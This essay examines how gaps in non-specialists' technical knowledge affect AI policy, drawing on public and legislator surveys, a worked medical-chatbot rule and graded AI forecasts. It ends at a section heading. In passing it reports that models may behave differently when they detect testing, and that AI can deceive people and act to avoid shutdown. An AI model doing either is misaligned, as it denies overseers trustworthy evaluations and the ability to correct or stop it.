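# How non-specialists' limited knowledge of technical feasibility affects AI policy debate

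## What technical feasibility means and why AI policy depends on it

In AI policy, technical feasibility means whether AI methods can achieve something at a given time, at an acceptable cost and reliability. Almost every proposal to govern AI depends on an assumption about feasibility, usually an unstated one. For example, companies can comply with a law that requires an off switch in every AI model, or a label on every AI-made image, only if someone can build a switch or label that works. If nobody can, companies will either ignore the law or withdraw the product, and the legislature may not have wanted either outcome.

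Most people who argue about such laws cannot check the assumption. Specialists build, test or study AI systems professionally. Everyone else with a stake in AI policy is a non-specialist, including most lawmakers, officials, campaigners and citizens. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the technology and adapt their rules to it.

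Technical knowledge differs from standing, which means having one's concerns and choices count in a decision, not merely be heard. A patient has an obvious claim to standing in a decision about medical chatbots even without knowing how they work, but people dispute how far such claims extend when a decision depends on technical facts.

### Four questions inside one

"Is it feasible?" can mean four things, and a proposal can pass on one and fail on another:

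- What can AI systems do now?
- What are they likely to do within the life of the law?
- Can anyone build the safeguard that the law calls for?
- Can anyone check whether companies comply?

Capability means what an AI system can do now when someone uses it well, which may be far more than a casual user sees. A lawmaker who watches a free chatbot get a sum wrong learns something about that chatbot but little about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Impressive demonstrations can mislead too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, describes capabilities as "jagged": the leading systems of early 2026 could answer graduate-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

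A law also has to fit the systems that exist when courts apply it, but major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the trend holds, that length would increase between 11-fold and 64-fold over two years of drafting. Rules can become outdated even when legislators expected growth. Some rules require closer supervision of models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers have since made large gains by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold does not count that extra computation.

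A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Some safeguards are routine, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. Others depend on unsolved research problems, especially alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Researchers cannot yet do this reliably. Policy documents seldom distinguish between the two kinds of safeguard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the main policy instruments for governing AI through its chips and computing power, and identifies what each one assumes about technical feasibility "without demonstrating it".

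A safeguard may work but leave inspectors nothing to inspect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers chips that would enforce rules on their own and concludes that fully automatic checking is unlikely to be feasible, partly because a chip cannot observe malicious intent. Verification may also become harder over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges one approach probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for future ones. Inspectors may also be able to verify compliance with a rule that does not serve its purpose. For example, they might confirm that a company trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that someone must still show that the limit addresses the danger that worried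 the legislature.

### Why AI is harder to judge than a bridge or a drug

Developers write the program that trains an AI model, and the model acquires its behaviour from data. Nobody designs that behaviour the way an engineer designs a bridge, choosing each part, knowing how much load the steel will take, and calculating before construction whether the bridge will stand.

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, starts as a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that can continue almost any text fluently. In the second stage,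 post-training, developers refine the base model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not. They repeatedly test and refine the model until they are satisfied with the results. What the model has learned is spread over billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular question leads to a particular answer.

So developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it after training. That makes a drug the closer comparison, since nobody can tell from a molecule alone whether it will cure anyone. But a drug trial tests one fixed substance against a named illness, while a chatbot takes any question that anyone types, and its developer may change it after release. The United Nations panel adds that AI has no equivalent of the independent assessment that drugs and aircraft go through. According to the panel, companies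 largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that the companies choose to share.

The tests can also mislead in ways that have no close parallel in medicine. A model's training data may have included the answers, or the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as offering unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

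What is technically feasible also changes over time. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, including mathematics and science problems that require novel insight, but the entry on mathematics was out of date before the year ended.

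### One rule, worked through

Suppose a legislature considers a rule that a chatbot must never give false medical advice. It would cover many conversations. The United Nations panel cites a report that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on medical consultation cases. Their recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Those models are now old, and the exact rates matter less than two other results. First, a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing scored worse than every model tested, with a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Second, most of the models' severe errors were omissions, where the model left out an action the patient needed. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later paper on medical testing, puts the share of omissions among severe errors at more than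 80%.

A chatbot that fails to mention an urgent scan has said nothing false, so the rule as written would miss most of the worst errors. *IatroBench* (2026) offers some support for this. Its six models each averaged at least 0.79 for harm by omission and at most 0.61 for harm from what they did say, though an AI model did the grading.

Specialists call a plausible but false statement from a language model a "hallucination". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) maintains that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. In the research paper of the same name, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays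 in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model can be expected to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, so the legislature's rule is feasible in the sense that a chatbot could fully obey it by refusing every medical question.

Between answering everything and refusing everything lies a trade-off, and OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on a test of factual questions (general ones, not medical):

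| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

The number of wrong answers fell by about two thirds and the number of right answers barely changed, but more than half the questions went unanswered. Developers can adjust this trade-off. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) shows that changing the reward a model receives in training for "I don't know" directly controls the balance between accuracy and false answers.

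Better models will probably ease the tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer errors while a law is in force. If OpenAI's argument is right, they will still not produce a chatbot that answers every question and never errs. Safeguards also help. In *First, do NOHARM*, clinical systems that retrieve reference material before answering had the lowest error rates.

Checking compliance requires first deciding what counts as wrong, and the usual standard is what doctors agree on. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* asked 1,298 UK adults to decide what to do in invented medical scenarios, most with a chatbot's help, and marked a decision correct if it matched the answer of the three physicians who had helped to draft the case. This measures what people do after the conversation, which can go wrong even when the chatbot's text is accurate. Doctors'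 limited time also restricts how much can be graded. The NOHARM test took 12,747 expert annotations for 1,100 tasks, and *No-Harm-Jury* proposes using a jury of AI models as graders because grading by physicians does not scale.

No finite test can prove that a chatbot will never make an error. If a chatbot made no errors in 1,100 representative cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.27% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 2,700 errors in a million conversations. Test cases also may not be representative of real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

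The questions so far are factual, even where the facts are uncertain. A version of the rule that a regulator could apply might require that, in cases graded by doctors, no more than X% of answers risk severe harm, including harm from omissions, and that the chatbot decline no more than Y% of questions. Specialists can estimate which pairs of X and Y are achievable today and which might be in three years, but technical expertise is not enough to choose between them. That choice depends on how much harm people will tolerate for how much help, and on whether they think the chatbot should be compared with a good doctor or with no advice at all. People who accept all the figures above could still want different rules. If the chatbot declines to answer, a patient who has a doctor may call them, but someone without one may go without advice, and the 37% figure suggests how much harm that can cause.

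### Thinking too much possible, and too little

People can overestimate or underestimate what is feasible. Someone who expects a useful medical chatbot that never makes mistakes is overestimating. A person who hears that hallucinations are inevitable and concludes that no rule about them is worth writing is underestimating, and the drop from 75% to 26% wrong answers is evidence against that view. Overestimates lead to laws that nobody can obey and public spending on systems that do not work. Underestimates leave preventable harm in place or leave the law unprepared for systems that arrive earlier than expected. One person can make both mistakes at once. A legislator who underestimates what models can do and overestimates the safeguards will see little danger and trust the safeguards to prevent it.

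In 2023, Chatham House, a London policy institute, warned policymakers against overestimating what AI could do. It objected that governments were stretching AI policy to cover technologies that might not exist for years, and that national strategies gave hoped-for benefits the same weight as known harms. Much of this criticism was fair. But Chatham House also called the technology "inherently limited" in its capacity to replicate human intelligence, and said language models could perhaps write "a passable high school essay". Less than three years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems were passing professional licensing exams in law and medicine. Chatham House had acknowledged that breakthroughs might be near, but a legislature that relied on its description of AI would still have underestimated the technology.

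The deficit model is the view that the public disagrees with specialists because it lacks information, and that supplying the information ends the disagreement. Applied to AI, it implies that better information would correct both kinds of error and end the disputes over policy. Many efforts to educate the public and lawmakers about AI are based on this assumption, which researchers can test by informing people and measuring what changes.

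## What the public and lawmakers know about how AI works

Pollsters have measured some of what the public knows about AI by asking factual questions and counting the correct answers. The evidence on lawmakers is much weaker, consisting mostly of interviews, the rules on which AI tools they may use at work, and estimates of their knowledge by people who meet them.

### What the public knows

The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research questioned 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and weighted the answers to match the national population. Their own analysis dealt with attitudes to AI, but they also released the full dataset. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, used it to work out how people had done on the factual questions:

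| Question | Chose the correct answer | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | 86%: write and answer questions with text | 5% each: play video games; control robots |
| How did the AI learn to write? | 39%: by reading huge amounts of text | 33%: programmers wrote down rules |
| What is it doing when it answers? | 28%: guessing which words come next | 45%: looking up the exact answer in a database |
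| What is a hallucination? | 51%: the AI makes something up | 21%: the AI creates images in its mind |

Most people know what a chatbot is for, but far fewer know how it produces an answer. When asked, 28% of respondents chose the correct option out of four, barely more than the 25% expected from blind guessing. The wrong answers were too uneven to be blind guesses, however, since 45% chose the database, 21% a script of prewritten responses, and only 6% a human writing each reply in the background. Many people seem to picture something like a search engine, but a language model has no stored file of answers.

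The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents probably could not answer "not sure", and some of the 45% may have picked the database only because it sounded plausible. Others may have picked it because they had seen a chatbot search the web and list its sources, which several popular ones could do by August 2025. They might fairly say that it looks things up, but they would still be wrong about the "exact answer", because the model writes the reply itself and can misreport the pages it found.

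The idea that programmers wrote the rules is further from the truth and matters more for policy. If programmers had written them, a company could stop a chatbot from giving false medical advice by finding and deleting the faulty rule.

The survey's margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, so small gaps between subgroups are weak evidence of real differences. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 2 points. The survey's margin is presumably larger because of the weighting.

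Knowing that a chatbot predicts words does not tell anyone how much it can do by predicting words. The same description fits the weakest chatbot and the strongest frontier model. A more direct test of what people think AI can do is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. For each item on a list of things AI might do, respondents said whether AI already could, when it would be able to, or that it never would. The pollsters then scored the answers out of 16:

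| Score | Share of respondents | Share expected from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | 4% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 56% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 40% |

The last column is a rough calculation. It assumes that "already can" counted as correct for anything AI can already do, and that any other answer counted as correct for anything it can't. On that assumption, the public clearly knows something, but a person can get a moderate score while knowing almost nothing.

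Respondents did well on questions about familiar uses of AI, such as translation and film recommendations. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can take actions to avoid being shut down.

There are reasons to doubt the answer key. It treats AI's inability to feel genuine emotions as a settled fact, which many philosophers would dispute. It also gives points for knowing about deception and resistance to shutdown, behaviours that the Future of Life Institute warns about. People who have heard and believed those warnings therefore score higher, which may account for part of the link that Bryson Gillette reports between high scores and support for strict regulation. The key also goes out of date quickly. It marks "AI can run a successful company" as false, which was correct in October 2025 but might not be a year later.

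### Why familiarity is a poor measure

Many surveys ask people how much they have heard about AI or how often they use it, instead of testing their knowledge. In a 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67% said they had used it at least a few times in the past month. Those figures alone could make the public seem well informed.

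Even figures on AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the Searchlight data, about 30% of adults used AI chatbots at least sometimes and 42% had never used one. Weeks later, Bryson Gillette found 46% using AI tools at least weekly. Its question also mentioned image generators and AI assistants, which probably explains much of the gap.

Using AI is only loosely related to knowing how it works. Among regular users in the Searchlight data, 27% knew what a chatbot does when it answers, about the same as everyone else. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% against 52%), but that difference could easily be chance. Frequent users did better, however, on how AI learns to write. In Bryson Gillette's survey, high and moderate scorers used AI about as much as adults in general. Low scorers were more likely never to have tried it, so people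 who have never used AI may know less about it, even if heavy users don't know more than other users.

Self-rated knowledge can be worse than uninformative. Bryson Gillette asked whether AI that matches skilled human experts would be developed or prevented. Among people who called their own knowledge of AI advanced or expert, 25% expected it to be prevented, against 12% of those who claimed only a basic understanding. By test score the pattern reversed: 8% of high scorers expected prevention, against 26% of low scorers. A pollster who relied on self-ratings would report that knowledgeable people are the most doubtful that such AI will arrive, and one who relied on test scores would report the opposite. (How well the public's forecasts have turned out is a separate matter.)

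Knowing how AI works also differs from knowing what it can do, and the two surveys suggest that different people have each kind of knowledge. A single "AI literacy" score would hide this difference. When asked how AI learns to write, older respondents in Mishra's survey tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules, and Generation Z did best. In Bryson Gillette's test of capabilities, nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, and the low scorers were disproportionately young. High scorers most often got their AI information from science communicators and traditional news, while low scorers relied on social media and traditional news. Perhaps older people read more reporting on what AI systems have done and have had less reason to learn how they are built. The surveys used different samples and questions, so this is only a guess.

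### What lawmakers say about their own use

In September 2026 reporters at the news site Axios asked members of Congress and state governors whether they used AI, and more than two dozen said that they never had or rarely did (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*). Several hold powerful positions. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". James Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, does not use it either. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said in late 2025 that he did not think he had ever used it.

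These interviews covered two dozen people, about 4% of the 585 members of Congress and governors, who were not randomly selected. The closest thing to an overall estimate is an unnamed Republican senator's remark to Axios that the number of colleagues who use AI is "not very high".

The answers also show that self-reports of AI use are unreliable. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse did not think he used AI, apart from the AI response that appears when he searches on Google. Senator Susan Collins does not seek AI out, but it "pops up" on her phone. Representative Maxine Waters could not remember whether she had used it. If reading an AI summary above search results counts as use, several of these lawmakers use AI without considering themselves users.

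The article's examples only partly support its title's claim that age is to blame. The two oldest non-users it names are 83. But Bobby Scott, 79, uses AI every day, and Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. Johnson is 54, and Kentucky governor Andy Beshear, who uses little beyond search summaries, is 48.

Asking only the members also misses most of the AI use in Congress. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a report by the Washington Post, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. Their offices use chatbots to write speeches, sort letters from constituents, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. Representative Cleo Fields does not use AI, but his press secretary says it saves her three or four hours a week. An aide to Anna Paulina Luna pasted a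 chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill.

So an office may have plenty of experience with AI even if the member has none. How much of that experience reaches the member is unknown, and drafting a press release with a chatbot teaches staff very little about whether a safeguard is technically feasible. Most of the staff interviewed did not know their own chamber's rules on AI.

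### Estimates and small samples

An adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs British parliamentarians on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated that 80–85% of those the group had briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. Campaigners cite this figure, but it is based on impressions from meetings rather than a test, and "somewhat familiar" could cover anything from having tried ChatGPT once to reading about AI every week. ControlAI also has a reason to see lawmakers as needing briefings, since it provides them.

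The selection of parliamentarians could bias the estimate in either direction. Parliament as a whole knows less than the estimate implies if those who accept a meeting about AI are more interested than their colleagues, and more if they accept because they feel ignorant. The estimate is believable and consistent with what American lawmakers say about themselves, but it isn't enough to compare countries or show whether knowledge is improving.

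Formal surveys of legislators tend to have few respondents. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 US state legislators, fewer than 2% of the roughly 7,400 in office. Even if those 129 were a random sample, any percentage based on all of them could be off by about nine points. They probably were not typical either, because legislators who answer a survey about AI are likely to care more about it than those who do not.

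Nobody seems to have given legislators the kind of quiz that Searchlight gave the public, so there is no good evidence on whether lawmakers know more or less about AI than their voters.

### What the Senate allows

Some senators want to try the most capable AI tools but cannot do so at work. In *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*, McDaniel (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Senate offices have chatbots such as ChatGPT but are not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety.

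The Sergeant at Arms, who runs the Senate's computer systems, approved three chatbots only in March 2026. According to 404 Media, which published the memo, each Senate employee can have one free licence for either Gemini Chat or ChatGPT Enterprise, and can also use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The memo describes Copilot as helping with routine work such as drafting, summarising and preparing talking points. FedScoop adds that the memo refers users to a Senate AI policy that is not public.

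The excluded tools are mainly agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for instance by opening files, running programs and correcting their own mistakes. Chen (2026) explains in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, a summary of the NPR story, that Senate policy prohibits any platform that can independently access internal drives, email or other Senate resources. The excluded tools include Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

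The security reason for the restriction is sensible, since an agent that can read a senator's email can also leak or delete it. But a senator who knows AI only through an approved chatbot has not seen a system complete a long task without help, and may underestimate the technology that proposed laws would cover.

The title of a public radio item, KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026), exaggerates the restriction. The House has cleared Claude as well as the three chatbots that the Senate allows. The Senate's list covers official work, so a senator can presumably still try an agent at home or watch someone else use one.

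Access to AI tools also does not guarantee that people use them. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and made them available to offices in January 2026. The Washington Post reported that about half were in use by August.

### Small staffs with little time

The most common explanation for lawmakers' limited knowledge is that they have small staffs and little time. Legislators vote on hundreds of subjects besides AI, including defence, housing and health. The amendment with the stray chatbot text was one of hundreds filed to a single bill. To check one claim about feasibility, such as whether companies can reliably label AI-made images, someone has to find the research, understand the tests and assess whether the results still hold for current models. That could take a knowledgeable person days, and most offices do not have one.

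State legislatures have even less staff support. In South Dakota, lawmakers have no full-time staff. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator there, uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. For a legislator without staff, a chatbot does the work staff would do. It may well improve that work, but it cannot replace a colleague who would notice an error. If the chatbot produces a false claim that a safeguard exists, nobody else in the office is likely to catch it.

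In the opinion piece *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues that Congress is confused about technical matters because it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, whose specialists had advised members on new technologies since the 1970s. On this view, members lack experts to consult, and hiring more generalist staff would not solve the problem.

How much a member personally knows about AI seems to depend a good deal on interest, not only on time and staff. The committee leaders who told Axios that they do not use AI have more help than most members, because they can draw on committee staff as well as their own offices. Beyer found time for a master's degree. Staffing probably matters more for whether the office can check what lobbyists, campaigners and companies tell it.

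### Must a lawmaker use AI to regulate it?

Lawmakers disagree about whether it matters that some of them don't use AI. Senator John Hickenlooper, who says he uses AI for everything, could not believe that some of his colleagues never do. Senator Jim Banks said only that experience with AI helps when legislating on it. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, argued that use matters because people have to understand what AI can do before they can work out what to do about it.

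Senator Tim Kaine said he has read a lot about AI and trusts his own judgement more than the technology's. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told Axios in a statement that nobody needs to take heroin to know it should be regulated.

Pallone's comparison works well for deciding whether to regulate, because people can learn from victims, doctors and statistics that something does harm, and personal experience adds little. It helps less in deciding what a rule should require. Heroin does not change from year to year, and a ban on selling it does not depend on an unsolved engineering problem. But the error rate that developers of medical chatbots can achieve keeps changing.

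Using a chatbot would not reveal its error rate. Officials who approve a drug read the trial results and do not take the drug themselves. Similarly, a senator who asked a chatbot 50 medical questions would learn less about its error rate than from reading the results of one test graded by doctors. Lawmakers would also learn almost nothing from personal use about whether inspectors could check compliance, or what models will be able to do in three years.

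The surveys of the public give Hickenlooper's side only modest support, since regular users were no better than others at saying what a chatbot does when it answers. Users who check the output may learn more. Many congressional staff told the Washington Post that they knew the tools' limits, including that chatbots sometimes invent bills. Staff who look up a bill and find that it doesn't exist are likely to remember that chatbots hallucinate.

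What people learn about AI also depends on which tool they try. Kaine has mostly used a tool that summarises email chains and, he says, often gets them wrong. His judgement of that tool is fair, but it is a poor guide to what frontier models can do. The House's version of Copilot is designed to decline political requests, so it refuses to criticise parties or politicians. A member who asks it for an attack on an opponent might conclude from the refusal that AI cannot write one.

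Using AI may also change people's policy views without teaching them much about how it works. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, the same share as among people who scored low on the capabilities test. Support was 52% among people who work in AI and machine learning. Perhaps enthusiasts use AI more, or people in the industry have an interest in its growth. An unnamed Republican senator suspects that never having used AI leads some colleagues in Congress to reject it by reflex. Neither the survey nor the senator's suspicion establishes causation.

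Banks's modest version of the claim seems right: some use helps, particularly for lawmakers who have never tried AI. But casual use of a basic chatbot is a weak substitute for reading test results, and it may make a lawmaker more confident in a mistaken view. Lawmakers with only an hour to spare would probably learn more by watching an agent work through a long task than by chatting with the tools they already have.

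## How forecasts by the public and by specialists have turned out

A gap in knowledge matters for policy only if the people who know more also judge better. Forecasts with dates can be used to test whether they do, because most eventually turn out right or wrong. Since 2022, researchers have asked specialists, skilled general forecasters and ordinary people the same questions about AI, and enough of the dates have passed to compare some answers with what happened.

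So far, specialists' forecasts have been more accurate than the public's, but both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. On some questions, the specialists' error was larger than the gap between their forecasts and the public's.

### Who makes the forecasts

Most of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists the panel's experts as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier tournaments on geopolitical questions, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panellists give numerical forecasts, such as the probability of an event by a certain date, and explain their reasoning.

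More than half of these experts are economists or policy researchers, not people who build AI, but forecasts differed little between the expert groups. When the institute compared the groups, 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The ability to build a model is therefore probably not what separates LEAP's experts from the public, and following the field closely may be enough to explain the difference.

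The public panel may also make the public look better at forecasting than it is. The institute weighted the panel to match the US population, but most of its members were unusually engaged participants in earlier research.

In the first three waves, in 2025, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. For example, 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning on which scores have risen quickly, by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public. (A test is saturated when scores are so high that it stops being useful.) The public also expected AI to assist with 10% of US working hours in 2030, while the experts expected 18%.

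### Forecasts against events

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, scored many of these forecasts in October 2026. The table combines figures from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, with LEAP's own:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030? | 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected it | Best score 94% by September 2026 |
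| How long a software task can AI do with 80% success by the end of 2026? | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| What share of work tasks will AI assist by the end of 2025? | Most said about 4% | 5.7% |
| What will OpenAI and Anthropic earn, at an annual rate, by the end of 2026? | Superforecasters said $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The second row uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This "time horizon" measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of the LEAP survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May and included a question about this measure.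 The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed METR had added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and the record had doubled. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year and judged in October that this was on track.

The same wave asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, roughly a working day. Put next to the answers for 2026, the medians imply that every group expected progress to slow sharply:

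| Group | Expected at the end of 2026 | Expected year for eight hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 10–20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2½–3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7–8 years |

The last column is a rough calculation from group medians, and few panellists are likely to have had such a doubling time in mind. The United Nations panel, however, cites an estimated doubling time of four to seven months. At that pace, a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 would reach eight hours by about the end of February 2027. The experts' forecast would then be about three years too late, and the public's about ten years too late.

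The groups' forecasts barely differed for the next eight months. They diverged over the longer run, where the answer depends on whether someone projects a steady percentage growth rate forward. Todd admits he got this wrong too, because he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others by 2040. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers were more doubtful, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of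 this kind.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had set the system to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems a week earlier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, which shows that people with access to the unreleased model underestimated it days before the result.

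Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, and that two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". The institute's prizes also depend on mathematicians coming to understand a proof, which will take longer.

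The fact that the event happened does not count against experts who gave it a 60% chance, since they thought it more likely than not. Its timing is more surprising. If the median expert thought the chance was the same in every year up to 2040, it would have to be about 6% a year to add up to 60%. The chance they gave to the event happening when it did would then be about 6%, or lower if they expected most of the chance to come later, as AI improved. One such surprise is not enough to discredit a forecaster, because events with a 6% chance do sometimes happen.

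A single event can give more evidence about which experts to believe. The most optimistic quarter of experts had put the chance of the event happening by 2040 at 81% or higher, and the most pessimistic quarter at 30% or lower. Spread evenly over the years, 81% means about a 10% chance in the first year and 30% means about 2%. Since the event happened in that first year, a reader who had found the two views equally credible should now favour the optimistic one by between four and five to one.

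The Riemann proof adds less evidence that experts are too cautious than an independent second success would, because the same improvement in AI made both successes more likely. The same is true of FrontierMath. The experts' several misses in mathematics and coding are closer to one large miss than to several independent ones, and they are little evidence of whether experts are also too cautious about driverless cars or new drugs.

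### A test with more questions

Judging forecasters properly takes many questions on different subjects. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, comes closer to that. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

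| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Knowing the subject helped on the AI questions. Experts gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters, but still put each one below 50%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

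Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so this is evidence that laypeople forecast worse in general, but only indirect evidence about how well they forecast AI.

Individual forecasters, expert or not, were no more accurate than two simple methods, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

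### Forecasts that were too fast

Experts can also overestimate technological progress. In the same tournament, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Some well-known predictions about AI were also premature. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public claims, had settled five predictions by early September 2026 and marked four as missed. Those four include the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a very small sample, and a poor success rate is to be expected because the site picks the "loudest" predictions. Todd is less critical of the heads of AI companies, writing that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

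*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Many readers thought it absurdly fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own group's scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but it was closer than the forecasts of many people who dismissed it.

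Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. The big underestimates have been about what AI systems can do and how much customers pay for them.

### A question that LEAP misreported

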